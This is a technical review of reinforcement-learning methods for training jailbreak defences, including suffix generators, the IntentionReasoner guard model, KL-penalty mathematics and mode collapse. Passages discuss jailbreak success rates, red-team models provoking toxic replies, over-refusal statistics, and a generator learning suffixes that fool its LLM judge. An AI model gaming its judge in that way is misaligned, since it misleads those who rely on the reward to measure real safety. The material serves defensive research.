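An alternative is to use a different reward for each kind of prompt, so that usefulness cannot compensate for harm. Kim and colleagues apply their safety score only to harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, a reward model rates how well the answer completes the task, and a formula converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. Their answering model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the program multiplies either score by 1 if the reasoning has the right format and by 0 if it does not. A good answer in the wrong format therefore gets no credit, whereas it would get some if the scores were added.

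Kim and colleagues report that separate rewards work better than a single preference reward, where the same reward model scores the answers to every prompt. The advantage in their experiment was fairly narrow. When they plotted resistance to attack against willingness to answer harmless prompts, the results for both designs lay close to the same curve, but separate rewards covered more of it, including safer settings than the single reward reached. The main benefit was more choice over the balance between resistance and willingness, which Kim and colleagues set by varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%.

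The harmless prompts also need to include difficult ones. Half of the harmless prompts that Kim and colleagues collected sound dangerous, and including them reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a related problem in a guard model, which labels queries as harmless or harmful and explains why. When the harmless queries used for reinforcement learning resembled those from earlier supervised training, the guard received a nearly perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless queries in testing.

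A suffix method could adopt separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts without much change. The training program would need labels for the harmful prompts to choose the right score, but the generator would not need those labels after training. Kaneko and colleagues' rewriting method also trains on both kinds of prompt, though its reward is based on similarity.

### IntentionReasoner's four labels and five rewards

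Many prompts fall somewhere between harmful and harmless. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a guard model to sort queries into four levels. For each query, the model writes out the user's possible good and bad intentions, chooses a level, and usually rewrites the query.

| Label | Meaning | What happens to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unharmful | No potential for harm | The guard may make it clearer |
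| Borderline unharmful | Mostly harmless, slight risk of misuse | The guard may make it clearer |
| Borderline harmful | High-risk topic or ambiguous intent | The guard rewrites it to remove the risk |
| Completely harmful | Clear intent to do harm | The guard refuses it |

The guard labelled a question about Gandalf's marital status completely unharmful. It labelled a request for the tax records of Princess Mononoke, a film character, borderline unharmful, and rewrote it as a question about legal ways to find the records. It labelled a request for tips on avoiding tracking by the authorities only borderline harmful, because the user might just want privacy.

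Shen and colleagues built versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They first trained them on about 163,000 queries for which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the reasoning, labels and rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning on about 24,000 selected queries, and dropped the KL penalty to encourage exploration. The reward is a plain sum,

R = R_f + R_c + R_s + R_u + R_l.

The format reward R_f is 1 if the output contains exactly one correctly marked section of each kind, and 0 otherwise.

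The classification reward R_c is 1 for the right label and 0.5 for certain near misses, such as labeling a completely harmful query "borderline harmful". Labeling a borderline harmful query "completely harmful" scores 0, which discourages the guard from refusing queries that it could make safe.

The safety reward R_s is 1 if WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, labels the rewritten query safe, or if the guard declines to rewrite a completely harmful query. R_s depends only on the query, so it does not measure whether the target's reply is safe.

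The utility reward R_u comes from a reward model that scores the target model's reply to the rewritten query. For the two unharmful labels, the reward model compares the reply with the original query, which discourages rewrites that change the question. For borderline harmful queries, half the score is based on the original query and half on the rewrite, because removing the harm requires changing the meaning somewhat. Completely harmful queries get no utility score, so R_u does not reward helpful answers to attacks.

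The length reward R_l depends mostly on the length of the rewrite, with a fifth of its weight on the length of the reply. A 20-token query can grow to 60 tokens without losing any of the reward for query length, while a 200-token query can grow only to 300. Shen and colleagues added the reply-length term because their reward model tends to score long replies higher.

To keep the utility reward on the same scale as the others, the training program compares the outputs for a single query, of which there are eight:

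R_u,i → (R_u,i − min R_u) / (max R_u − min R_u).

After normalisation, the best of the eight has a utility reward of 1 and the worst has 0. This prevents the imbalance in Huang and colleagues' sum, but it can magnify trivial differences. If the raw scores run only from 5.00 to 5.01, the normalised scores still run from 0 to 1.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), likewise compares the outputs within each group and needs no value function. The advantage of each output is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The guard learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all identical, and using five separate scores makes such groups less likely.

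Shen and colleagues also chose their training queries to avoid uniform results. They had the guard rewrite each harmless query four times and kept only queries for which one to three of the rewrites led to a better reply than the original query did. When they included queries that were too hard, the guard learned to copy them instead of improving them.

A suffix generator needs neither labels nor a special format, but the utility and length rewards would transfer to it easily. The utility score may suit suffixes better, because the user's original question stays in the prompt.

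### IntentionReasoner's results

On six sets of harmful and harmless queries, IntentionReasoner had both a lower ASR and less over-refusal than the 12 existing guards that Shen and colleagues tested. These are the overall results for its three versions and three of those guards:

| Guard model | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| IntentionReasoner 3B | 1.5% | 0.0% |
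| IntentionReasoner 1.5B | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 37.1% | 7.2% |

The over-refusal figures are not directly comparable. They count every harmless query that an existing guard labels harmful, but only those that IntentionReasoner labels completely harmful. A harmless query that IntentionReasoner labels borderline harmful and rewrites does not count, even if the rewrite leaves out what the user wanted to know. Some of the gap therefore comes from the scoring rule, although a rewritten query is often better for the user than a refusal.

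The safety figures have a similar weakness, because WildGuard supplied the safety reward in training and also judged the rewritten queries in this test. Four of the six test sets also come from the same collections as the training queries. The 7B version did equally well on the other two, with an ASR of at most 0.6% and over-refusal of at most 0.1%, so this overlap probably does not explain the whole result.

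A separate test used 50 harmful requests disguised by five jailbreak methods, with LLaMA Guard 3 as the judge. The 7B version reduced the average attack success rate from 74.4% to 0.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 40% to 0.8% on GPT-4o. WildGuard, used as a filter, reduced it to 5.6% on both. The 3B version left it at 4.8% on both, because ReNeLLM, one of the five methods, still succeeded 24% of the time.

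The effect on ordinary answers was mixed. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.1% to 41.3% when the 7B version rewrote its queries. The length-corrected rate went from 36.9% to 36.5%, so longer replies probably account for most of the gain. For DeepSeek-V3, a stronger target, the length-corrected rate fell from 66.3% to 62.5%. Shen and colleagues recommend rewriting only borderline queries when the target is a strong model.

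Shen and colleagues also tested the guards before reinforcement learning, which separates the effect of the rewards from that of the supervised examples. For the 7B version, reinforcement learning cut over-refusal from 4.1% to 0.0% and the ASR on the six query sets from 4.7% to 1.2%. It did not improve resistance to the five jailbreak methods. Averaged over four targets, the ASR rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for the 7B version, from 4.6% to 5.4% for the 3B and from 2.8% to 3.6% for the 1.5B. They conclude that jailbreak resistance came mainly from the supervised examples, while the rewards mostly made the guard more useful. The generator in BlueSuffix had no such examples, so all of its safety training came from the reward.

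## What the KL penalty does

The reward pushes the generator towards suffixes that pass the judge, while the KL penalty keeps it near the GPT-2 model it started from. For a given reward and penalty weight β, we can calculate the exact distribution of suffixes that training aims for.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the generator π and the reference policy π_ref on a prompt x, it is

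KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_s π(s | x) · log( π(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ).

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the generator's probability to the reference policy's, taken over the suffixes that the generator writes. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and 1 nat if the generator is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference policy to write each suffix it produces.

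The order of the two policies matters because the average uses the generator's probabilities. A suffix adds a lot to the divergence if the generator writes it often and GPT-2 almost never would, but it adds nothing directly once the generator has stopped writing it. If the generator drops suffixes that make up half of GPT-2's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore does little to stop the generator from dropping bad suffixes, but strongly discourages it from adopting ones that GPT-2 would hardly ever produce.

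### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_s π(s | x) · R(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R(s) is the average score of the suffix s. The solution is

π*(s | x) = (1/Z) · π_ref(s | x) · exp(R(s)/β).

The first factor, 1/Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1, where Z is the sum of π_ref(s | x) · exp(R(s)/β) over all suffixes. The second, π_ref(s | x), is the probability that the untrained GPT-2 generates the suffix. The third, exp(R(s)/β), rises with the suffix's score, from 1 for a suffix that always fails to e^(1/β) for one that always succeeds, so a smaller β favours successful suffixes more strongly.

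*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

R(s) = β · log( π*(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ) + β · log Z.

Substituting this for R(s) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only at π*.

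π* is the optimum over all possible distributions, but GPT-2 may be unable to represent it exactly, and training may stop before reaching it. A defence can therefore fail because the reward and β define a poor target, or because training does not get close to a good one.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that 20% of the suffixes GPT-2 would write for a certain prompt succeed. Suppose also that each suffix either always succeeds or always fails, so that R(s) is 1 or 0. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The success rate at the optimum is then

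0.2 · e^(1/β) / (0.2 · e^(1/β) + 0.8).

The table gives the result for four values of β. The last column repeats the calculation for a harder prompt, on which only one in a thousand of GPT-2's suffixes succeeds.

| β | Multiplier for a success | Success rate, starting from 20% | Divergence from GPT-2, starting from 20% | Success rate, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 nats | 0.3% |
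| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 nats | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% | 1.45 nats | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 1.61 nats | 96% |

The same β can thus protect nearly completely on an easy prompt and very little on a hard one. Reaching a 95% success rate, the level at which Zhao and colleagues planned to stop training, requires a β of about 0.23 or lower on the first prompt and about 0.10 or lower on the second.

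Raising the success rate from 20% to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.34 nats. The generator reaches this minimum by raising the probability of every successful suffix by one factor and lowering the probability of every unsuccessful suffix by another. If it raises some successful suffixes by a larger factor than others, it diverges further for the same success rate. On the harder prompt, the minimum is 6.36 nats.

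Real suffixes succeed only some of the time because the target samples its replies. At β = 0.2, a suffix that works half the time has a multiplier of 12, compared with 148 for one that always works. The optimum therefore favours reliable suffixes, and does so more strongly as β falls.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given evidence. The reference policy is the prior (the belief before the evidence), exp(R/β) represents the evidence, and π* is the posterior (the revised belief).

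Their derivation uses rewards that are never positive, so that the exponential can serve as a probability. Subtracting 1 from the zero-or-one score achieves this without changing π*. At β = 0.2, the likelihood of the evidence is then 1 for a successful suffix and e^−5, or about 0.0067, for a failed one. With a prior success probability of 20%, Bayes' rule gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0067) ≈ 97%, as in the table.

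On this reading, β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that the update is modest under a strong penalty and grows as the penalty weakens, until the reward is treated almost as absolute truth. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes GPT-2's distribution with all the failures removed.

A deployer could get that distribution without any training by drawing suffixes from GPT-2 until one passes the judge. Korbak and colleagues call this filtering, or rejection sampling. It takes five attempts on average for the prompt with a 20% success rate and a thousand for the harder prompt. Each attempt needs a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge. Training does this work in advance, so the generator needs only one attempt when a user is waiting.

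The Bayesian view explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, but, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments on training with human feedback, average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

### What GPT-2 contributes

Because π* multiplies GPT-2's probabilities, it favors whichever of two suffixes with equal reward is more likely under GPT-2. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token of web text, so it gives grammatical phrases a much higher probability than random strings. The KL penalty therefore helps keep the suffixes fluent.

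The KL penalty does not directly make replies safer, because it only keeps the sentinel close to the reference policy, GPT-2. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to refuse harmful requests or to be helpful, and it has no special tendency to follow a dangerous question with a warning. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 with no sentinel training as the sentinel while they trained a red-team model to provoke toxic replies from another GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. As the attacks improved, the toxicity of the replies rose about as much as it did without a sentinel, so the reference policy offered practically no defence in this experiment.

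The penalty can even discourage an obvious safety reminder. Suppose GPT-2 gives each token of a 20-token reminder a probability of about 5%. A generator that always wrote this reminder would have a divergence of about 60 nats. At β = 0.2, the deduction would be 12, while the maximum reward for a suffix is 1. Spreading the probability over many wordings would reduce the deduction, but a strong penalty would still favour text that GPT-2 might have written anyway. This could be one reason some of the sentinel's suffixes read like stray continuations of the prompt instead of warnings.

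The average score is between 0 and 1, so changing the generator can raise it by at most 1. Beyond 1/β nats from GPT-2, the penalty would exceed any possible gain, so the best generator is always within that distance. The limit is 5 nats at β = 0.2 and 100 nats at β = 0.01, and it applies to the whole suffix, regardless of its length.

A better reference policy would ease this conflict. A developer could first train GPT-2 on examples of good suffixes, then freeze a copy as the reference and start reinforcement learning from the trained model. If this raised the initial success rate on a hard prompt from 0.1% to 20%, the success rate at the optimum for β = 0.2 would rise from 13% to 97%. Huang et al. and Shen et al. both started by training their rewriting models on supervised examples.

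The two suffix papers justify the penalty differently. Zhao and colleagues say it can help prevent mode collapse, in which the generator writes nearly the same suffix for every prompt. Liu and colleagues say it stops the generator from producing gibberish, and they add separate bonuses for novelty and randomness to encourage variety. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, by a different team (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives both reasons, saying that the penalty preserves fluency and diversity.

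The formula for π* supports both to some extent. Gibberish has a very low probability under GPT-2, so it needs a much better score than fluent text to become common. If two suffixes have the same average score, π* keeps them in the same proportion as GPT-2, which preserves some variety. Small differences in score can still reduce variety when β is low.

But fluency under GPT-2 is a fairly weak standard. The sentinel suffix that ends "not to be confused with her here" begins "'t on TV at that or". Most of its short phrases are ordinary English, but the suffix as a whole is meaningless. The penalty discourages such text only to the extent that GPT-2 assigns it a low probability, and GPT-2 often produces rambling text itself, especially after an incoherent prompt.

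### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training programs estimate both the divergence and the policy gradient from the suffixes that the generator has just written. Lambert gives the procedure for the divergence in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training language models. The program runs the current model and the frozen copy over the sampled text, takes the log probability that each assigns to each token, subtracts one from the other and adds up the differences. This adds little computation for a suffix generator, because it takes only one extra pass through a small model.

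The result is the log-ratio used to adjust the reward in PPO, which researchers call the K1 estimator. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. Two alternatives are never negative. With r for the frozen copy's probability of a token divided by the generator's, the three are

K1 = −log r,  K2 = ½(log r)²,  K3 = r − 1 − log r.

A made-up case with two tokens shows the difference. Suppose the generator writes token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, while the reference policy writes them 30% and 70% of the time. The true KL divergence is then 0.192 nats.

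| Token sampled | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.192 |

K1 and K3 are both right on average, but K3 is very close with either token, while K1 is far off each time. K3 is clearly better for monitoring training here. But training also needs the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate.

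### In the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that training directly lowers. The program subtracts the KL estimate from the score as a fixed number if the penalty is in the reward, and differentiates the estimate if it is in the loss. Liu and colleagues put the penalty in the reward. Zhao and colleagues give only the overall objective, which is compatible with either choice.

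In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results alongside the gradient each choice gives in the two-token case. In that case, the generator writes A more often than the reference policy does, so the penalty should push A's probability down with a strength of 1.25.

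| Estimator and position | Push against A in the two-token case | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.25 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.003 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.25 | Stable, with lower scores |

Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average. The frozen copy's probability is a constant, so differentiating K1 gives only the direction that makes the sampled token more probable. Averaged over all tokens, these directions cancel out because the probabilities add up to 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the remaining noise may explain the instability. No value of β produces a working penalty when K1 is in the loss.

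K3 in the reward fails for a different reason. It deducts almost the same amount for A and B, so it barely favours either. It can even push the generator away from the reference policy. If the generator writes A 70% of the time and the reference policy would write it 40% of the time, K3 deducts 0.131 for A and 0.307 for B. B is already too rare, and this penalty makes it rarer. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the bias and variance of the gradient, and this reversal is one form the bias can take.

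Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with the two policies in the opposite order, calculated token by token. The two gradients are similar when the policies are close, which is why the push in the example is also 1.25 after rounding. They differ more as the generator moves away from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions from outside its training. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

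K2 also works in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that K2's gradient is correct on average when the samples come from the current policy, even though its estimate of the divergence is slightly biased. The paper also proposes a hybrid with K3's value and K2's gradient.

None of the four arrangements that Shah and colleagues tested gives exactly the right gradient once the policy has changed since generating the samples. The policy changes slightly during PPO's inner loop, which reuses each batch. Shah and colleagues studied a more extreme case by training on answers generated several updates earlier. Training could become unstable without a penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

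### Choosing β

If β is too high, the generator stays close to GPT-2 and protects the target poorly, especially against hard jailbreaks. This would show up quickly in the average score on the training prompts. If β is too low, the problem is harder to notice, because the score keeps rising while the suffixes turn into nonsense, repeat themselves or exploit the judge's mistakes.

Suppose that 20% of GPT-2's suffixes make the target safer and pass the judge 90% of the time, while another 1% fool the judge every time. Before training, the useful suffixes outnumber the deceptive ones by 20 to 1. At the optimum for β = 0.2, the ratio is still about 12 to 1. At β = 0.02, the deceptive ones outnumber the useful ones by about 7 to 1, because the multiplier turns a difference of 0.1 in the average score into a factor of 148. The penalty does not distinguish real successes from judging errors, but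 it limits how much a small advantage in score can increase the probability of a rare suffix. Capping the score at 1 also helps, because it rules out the rare, enormous scoring errors that can make a KL penalty completely ineffective.

Lambert gives the rule by which the 2019 work on human preferences adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ),  β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

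If the divergence is 50% above the target, the clip function cuts the error to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 updates. Repeated runs then end up at a similar distance from the reference policy, which makes them easier to compare. Setting a target in nats would also remove some of the guesswork caused by BlueSuffix's unreported suffix length, since the target means the same for a suffix of any length. Lambert notes that developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed β, or to none.

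Some papers define β differently, so values from other papers may not be directly comparable. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs*, for example, the penalty's weight is 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

A developer can also limit the divergence by stopping training when it reaches a set threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping this way. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the measured reward at a given divergence without raising the true reward that the measure stood for. Zhao and colleagues planned to stop early based on the judge's score, so their rule did not limit how far the generator could move before reaching that score.

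### Training without the penalty

Several recent training recipes for large models have no KL penalty. Lambert's examples include GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3, which use no reference policy. Lambert and his co-workers tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero in the final version.

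Removing the penalty does not necessarily move a model far from where it started. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the reward rose over about a million attempts, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated without continuing to climb. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to the original model. Each update can only reinforce something the model already writes.

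The case for dropping the penalty is weaker for suffix generators. Many of these recipes use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and Lambert points out that such rewards are much harder to over-optimise than a learned model's scores. Shah and colleagues' finding that lower values of β gave better results may not carry over either, because their reward checked each answer against the correct one. The judge in BlueSuffix is a language model, which can make mistakes. Lambert's other reason concerns long tasks with many tool calls, whereas a suffix generator writes one short piece of text. In TMax, instability grew after ten turns and did not appear below five.

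On the other hand, drifting from the reference policy can do less harm to a suffix generator than to most models. A large assistant that drifts may lose knowledge and skills that its users need, whereas a GPT-2 that only writes suffixes needs little beyond the ability to write readable text. Even that matters only if unreadable suffixes damage the target's answers or fail to work on other models. To find out whether the penalty does more good than harm, researchers could train the same generator at several values of β, including zero, and test each version with a second judge and on harmless prompts. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reports such a comparison.

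## Why the generator may repeat one suffix

Zhao and colleagues say that the KL penalty can help prevent mode collapse, but it does so only under certain conditions. A generator can lose variety in several ways. It may write different suffixes for different prompts but repeat the same suffix whenever it sees a given prompt. It may ignore the prompt and use the same few suffixes for every prompt. Or it may fill a suffix with repeated words.

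### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. It is zero if the generator always writes the same suffix, and ln(n) nats if it chooses equally among n suffixes. With S for the suffix and X for the prompt, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(S) = H(S | X) + I(S; X).

H(S | X) is the average entropy of the suffix for a single prompt. I(S; X) is the mutual information between suffix and prompt, which is zero if the suffix doesn't depend on the prompt. The table gives both for four imaginary generators, each serving 100 equally common prompts.

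| What the generator writes | Entropy for one prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One suffix for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One suffix per prompt, all different | 0 | 4.6 nats |
| Any of 100 suffixes, the same 100 for every prompt | 4.6 nats | 0 |
| Any of 100 suffixes, a different 100 for each prompt | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

Only the first row is complete mode collapse. The generator in the second row is predictable for any one prompt, but it may be an excellent defence. The third generator's output looks varied, but a program that picked suffixes from a list at random could replace it.

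Neither number measures how often words repeat within a suffix. A generator that picks a random word and writes it 20 times has as much entropy as one that picks a random word and builds a sensible sentence around it. Small language models often repeat themselves this way. Liu and colleagues shortened the replies of their smaller target models because those models tended to repeat one sentence many times, and GPT-2 is smaller than any of them. The KL penalty probably does little to prevent this, because once a word has appeared several times in a row, the frozen copy of GPT-2 also assigns a high probability to it appearing again.

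### How training favours an early success

Suppose that for a certain prompt GPT-2 writes suffix A 30% of the time, suffix B 10% of the time and useless text otherwise, and that A and B always work. Training then reinforces A three times as often as B, so A's lead grows.

The effect is easy to calculate if training has no KL penalty, takes many small steps, and adjusts a separate number for each of A, B and the useless text. When the failure rate has fallen to 5%, the generator writes A 87% of the time and B 8% of the time. If A and B had kept their original proportions, the figures would be 71% and 24%. With further training, A's share approaches 100%, even though B is just as good.

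If A and B start out equally likely, the average update favours neither. But each batch contains only a few samples, so one of them will get slightly ahead by chance, and further training widens the gap. Once the generator has almost stopped writing a suffix, that suffix rarely has a chance to earn reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this pattern in models trained to reason, which concentrate on the first high-reward solution they find and stop exploring others.

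Training on many different prompts can also push the generator toward one suffix. In a batch of 32 prompts, a general reminder that works on most of them can be reinforced many times, while a suffix tailored to one question is reinforced only when that question comes up. Training may therefore settle on the general reminder even if tailored suffixes would work slightly better.

Sampling settings can reduce variety before training begins. In their instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. That temperature makes likely tokens likelier, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

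Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL* that the training objective itself causes the collapse, whereas other researchers usually blame weak exploration. They propose dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the example above, A's reward becomes 3.3 and B's becomes 10. This cancels the advantage A gets from appearing more often, so training settles at equal shares. They recommend the change for algorithms without a separate value function, such as GRPO, but not for PPO, which both suffix papers use.

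### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents the generator from collapsing onto one output at the optimum. There, the probability of each output is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), so every output has some probability if the reference policy gives it some. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak because any nonzero probability satisfies it. A suffix could have a probability of one in a trillion, and users would almost never see it.

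GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They look at the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, which for suffixes s₁ and s₂ is

π*(s₁) / π*(s₂) = ( π_ref(s₁) / π_ref(s₂) ) · exp( (R(s₁) − R(s₂)) / β ).

When suffixes have equal scores, the exponential is 1, so their relative probabilities stay the same as under GPT-2 at any β. If GPT-2 gives one of several equally good suffixes a much higher probability than the others, the optimum does too.

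The ratio changes exponentially with the gap between two suffixes' scores. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 148 at β = 0.02, but by about 10^43 at β = 0.001, the value Liu and colleagues used for the sentinel. At β = 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies it by 22,000. With a penalty that weak, the best policy nearly always produces the same suffix for a given prompt, unless several suffixes have almost identical scores.

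A larger β can add variety, but it can also preserve GPT-2's preference for a worse suffix. Suppose one suffix works 90% of the time and another always works, but GPT-2 writes the first ten times as often as the second. At β = 0.1, the worse suffix is still nearly four times as likely as the better one. The two are equally likely at β = 0.043, and at β = 0.02 the better one is 15 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this switch in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. Their formula predicted a switch at a β of about 0.132, and it happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

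The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it does not by itself predict one suffix for all prompts. With a low β, the generator settles on the highest-scoring suffix for each prompt, which may differ between attacks. If the same reminder scores highest on every prompt, the generator repeats it, and mode collapse is then the correct solution to the problem as the developer set it. A strong penalty would make the suffixes vary with the prompt, since GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, but that variation would follow the prompt's topic and may have nothing to do with defence.

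Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the repetition. The usual penalty is reverse KL, which averages over the generator's own outputs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL's tendency to settle on one peak of a distribution. Its remedy adds a loss that matches each group of sampled answers to a target based on their rewards. This approximates forward KL, which averages over the target distribution instead. Because the answers come from the current model, the added loss probably cannot bring back a solution that the model no longer writes.

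GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL settles on one peak mainly when the model is too simple to represent several, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Language models do not have that limitation. They also show that a forward KL penalty does not guarantee variety. Its optimum is

π(s) = β · π_ref(s) / (Λ − R(s)),

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal scores again leave GPT-2's proportions unchanged. For two suffixes that start out equally likely and score 1 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.02 are about 10 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 under reverse KL. That is much milder, though one suffix still dominates.

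The formulas describe the end point of perfect training, but the path there also matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the full paper on dividing rewards by probabilities, argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and does so only with careful tuning. This fits the example of A and B, whose proportions drift during training although neither is better.

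### Experiments and a remedy

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs across several values of β ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most of them it was 1, which the untrained model was already more likely to give.

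The result is more extreme than we would expect from equal rewards alone. At the optimum, the trained model would give 1s and 2s in the same ratio as the untrained model. If most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the rest must have settled on 2, and the optimum cannot explain those runs because the untrained model favoured 1. Chance successes early in training are a more likely cause.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives a bonus to good outputs that the reference policy rarely writes. Among the outputs in a batch whose score reaches a threshold, the program picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every other good output s with

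R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(s) ).

Suppose GPT-2 writes z ten times as often as s, both score 1, and β is 0.02. The reward for s rises to 1.046, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1s and 2s almost equally often and still learned the format.

They also trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on user requests, using a reward model to score its answers. They then evaluated the trained model's answers with a different reward model and measured their variety in three ways. RLOO, like GRPO, is a common policy-gradient algorithm.

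| Training | Score from second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the score and two of the measures of variety, but it did not restore the untrained model's variety of meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version is clearly ahead on that measure.

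MARA is harder to use for suffixes because it needs several successful outputs for the same prompt. The BlueSuffix algorithm draws only one suffix per prompt in each round, so there is nothing to compare it with. The program would have to draw several, which would require more replies and verdicts.

MARA also aims to make every passing suffix equally likely, however strange its wording. Most possible suffixes are gibberish, so if a tiny share of them pass the judge, passing gibberish could greatly outnumber the readable suffixes. Training might never sample enough gibberish for this to matter, but MARA weakens the preference for fluent text that the KL penalty provides.

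### The sentinel's novelty and entropy bonuses

Liu and colleagues reward variety directly. They adapted a bonus from Hong and colleagues' red-teaming method and gave it to both the sentinel and the attacking model. For the sentinel it is

Σ_i λ_i · B_i(x*) − λ_E · log π(x* | x),

where x is the attacker's prompt, x* is the sentinel's text and the λs are weights. The first part is a novelty bonus. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and it is higher when the new text is less similar to earlier ones. In some runs they also penalised overlap in wording.

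The second part is an entropy bonus. A text's contribution is larger when the generator was unlikely to write it, so the average is highest when the generator spreads its probability widely. An appendix to GX-Chen and colleagues' paper gives the optimum when training has both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus of weight η:

π*(s | x) ∝ π_ref(s | x)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( R(s) / (β+η) ).

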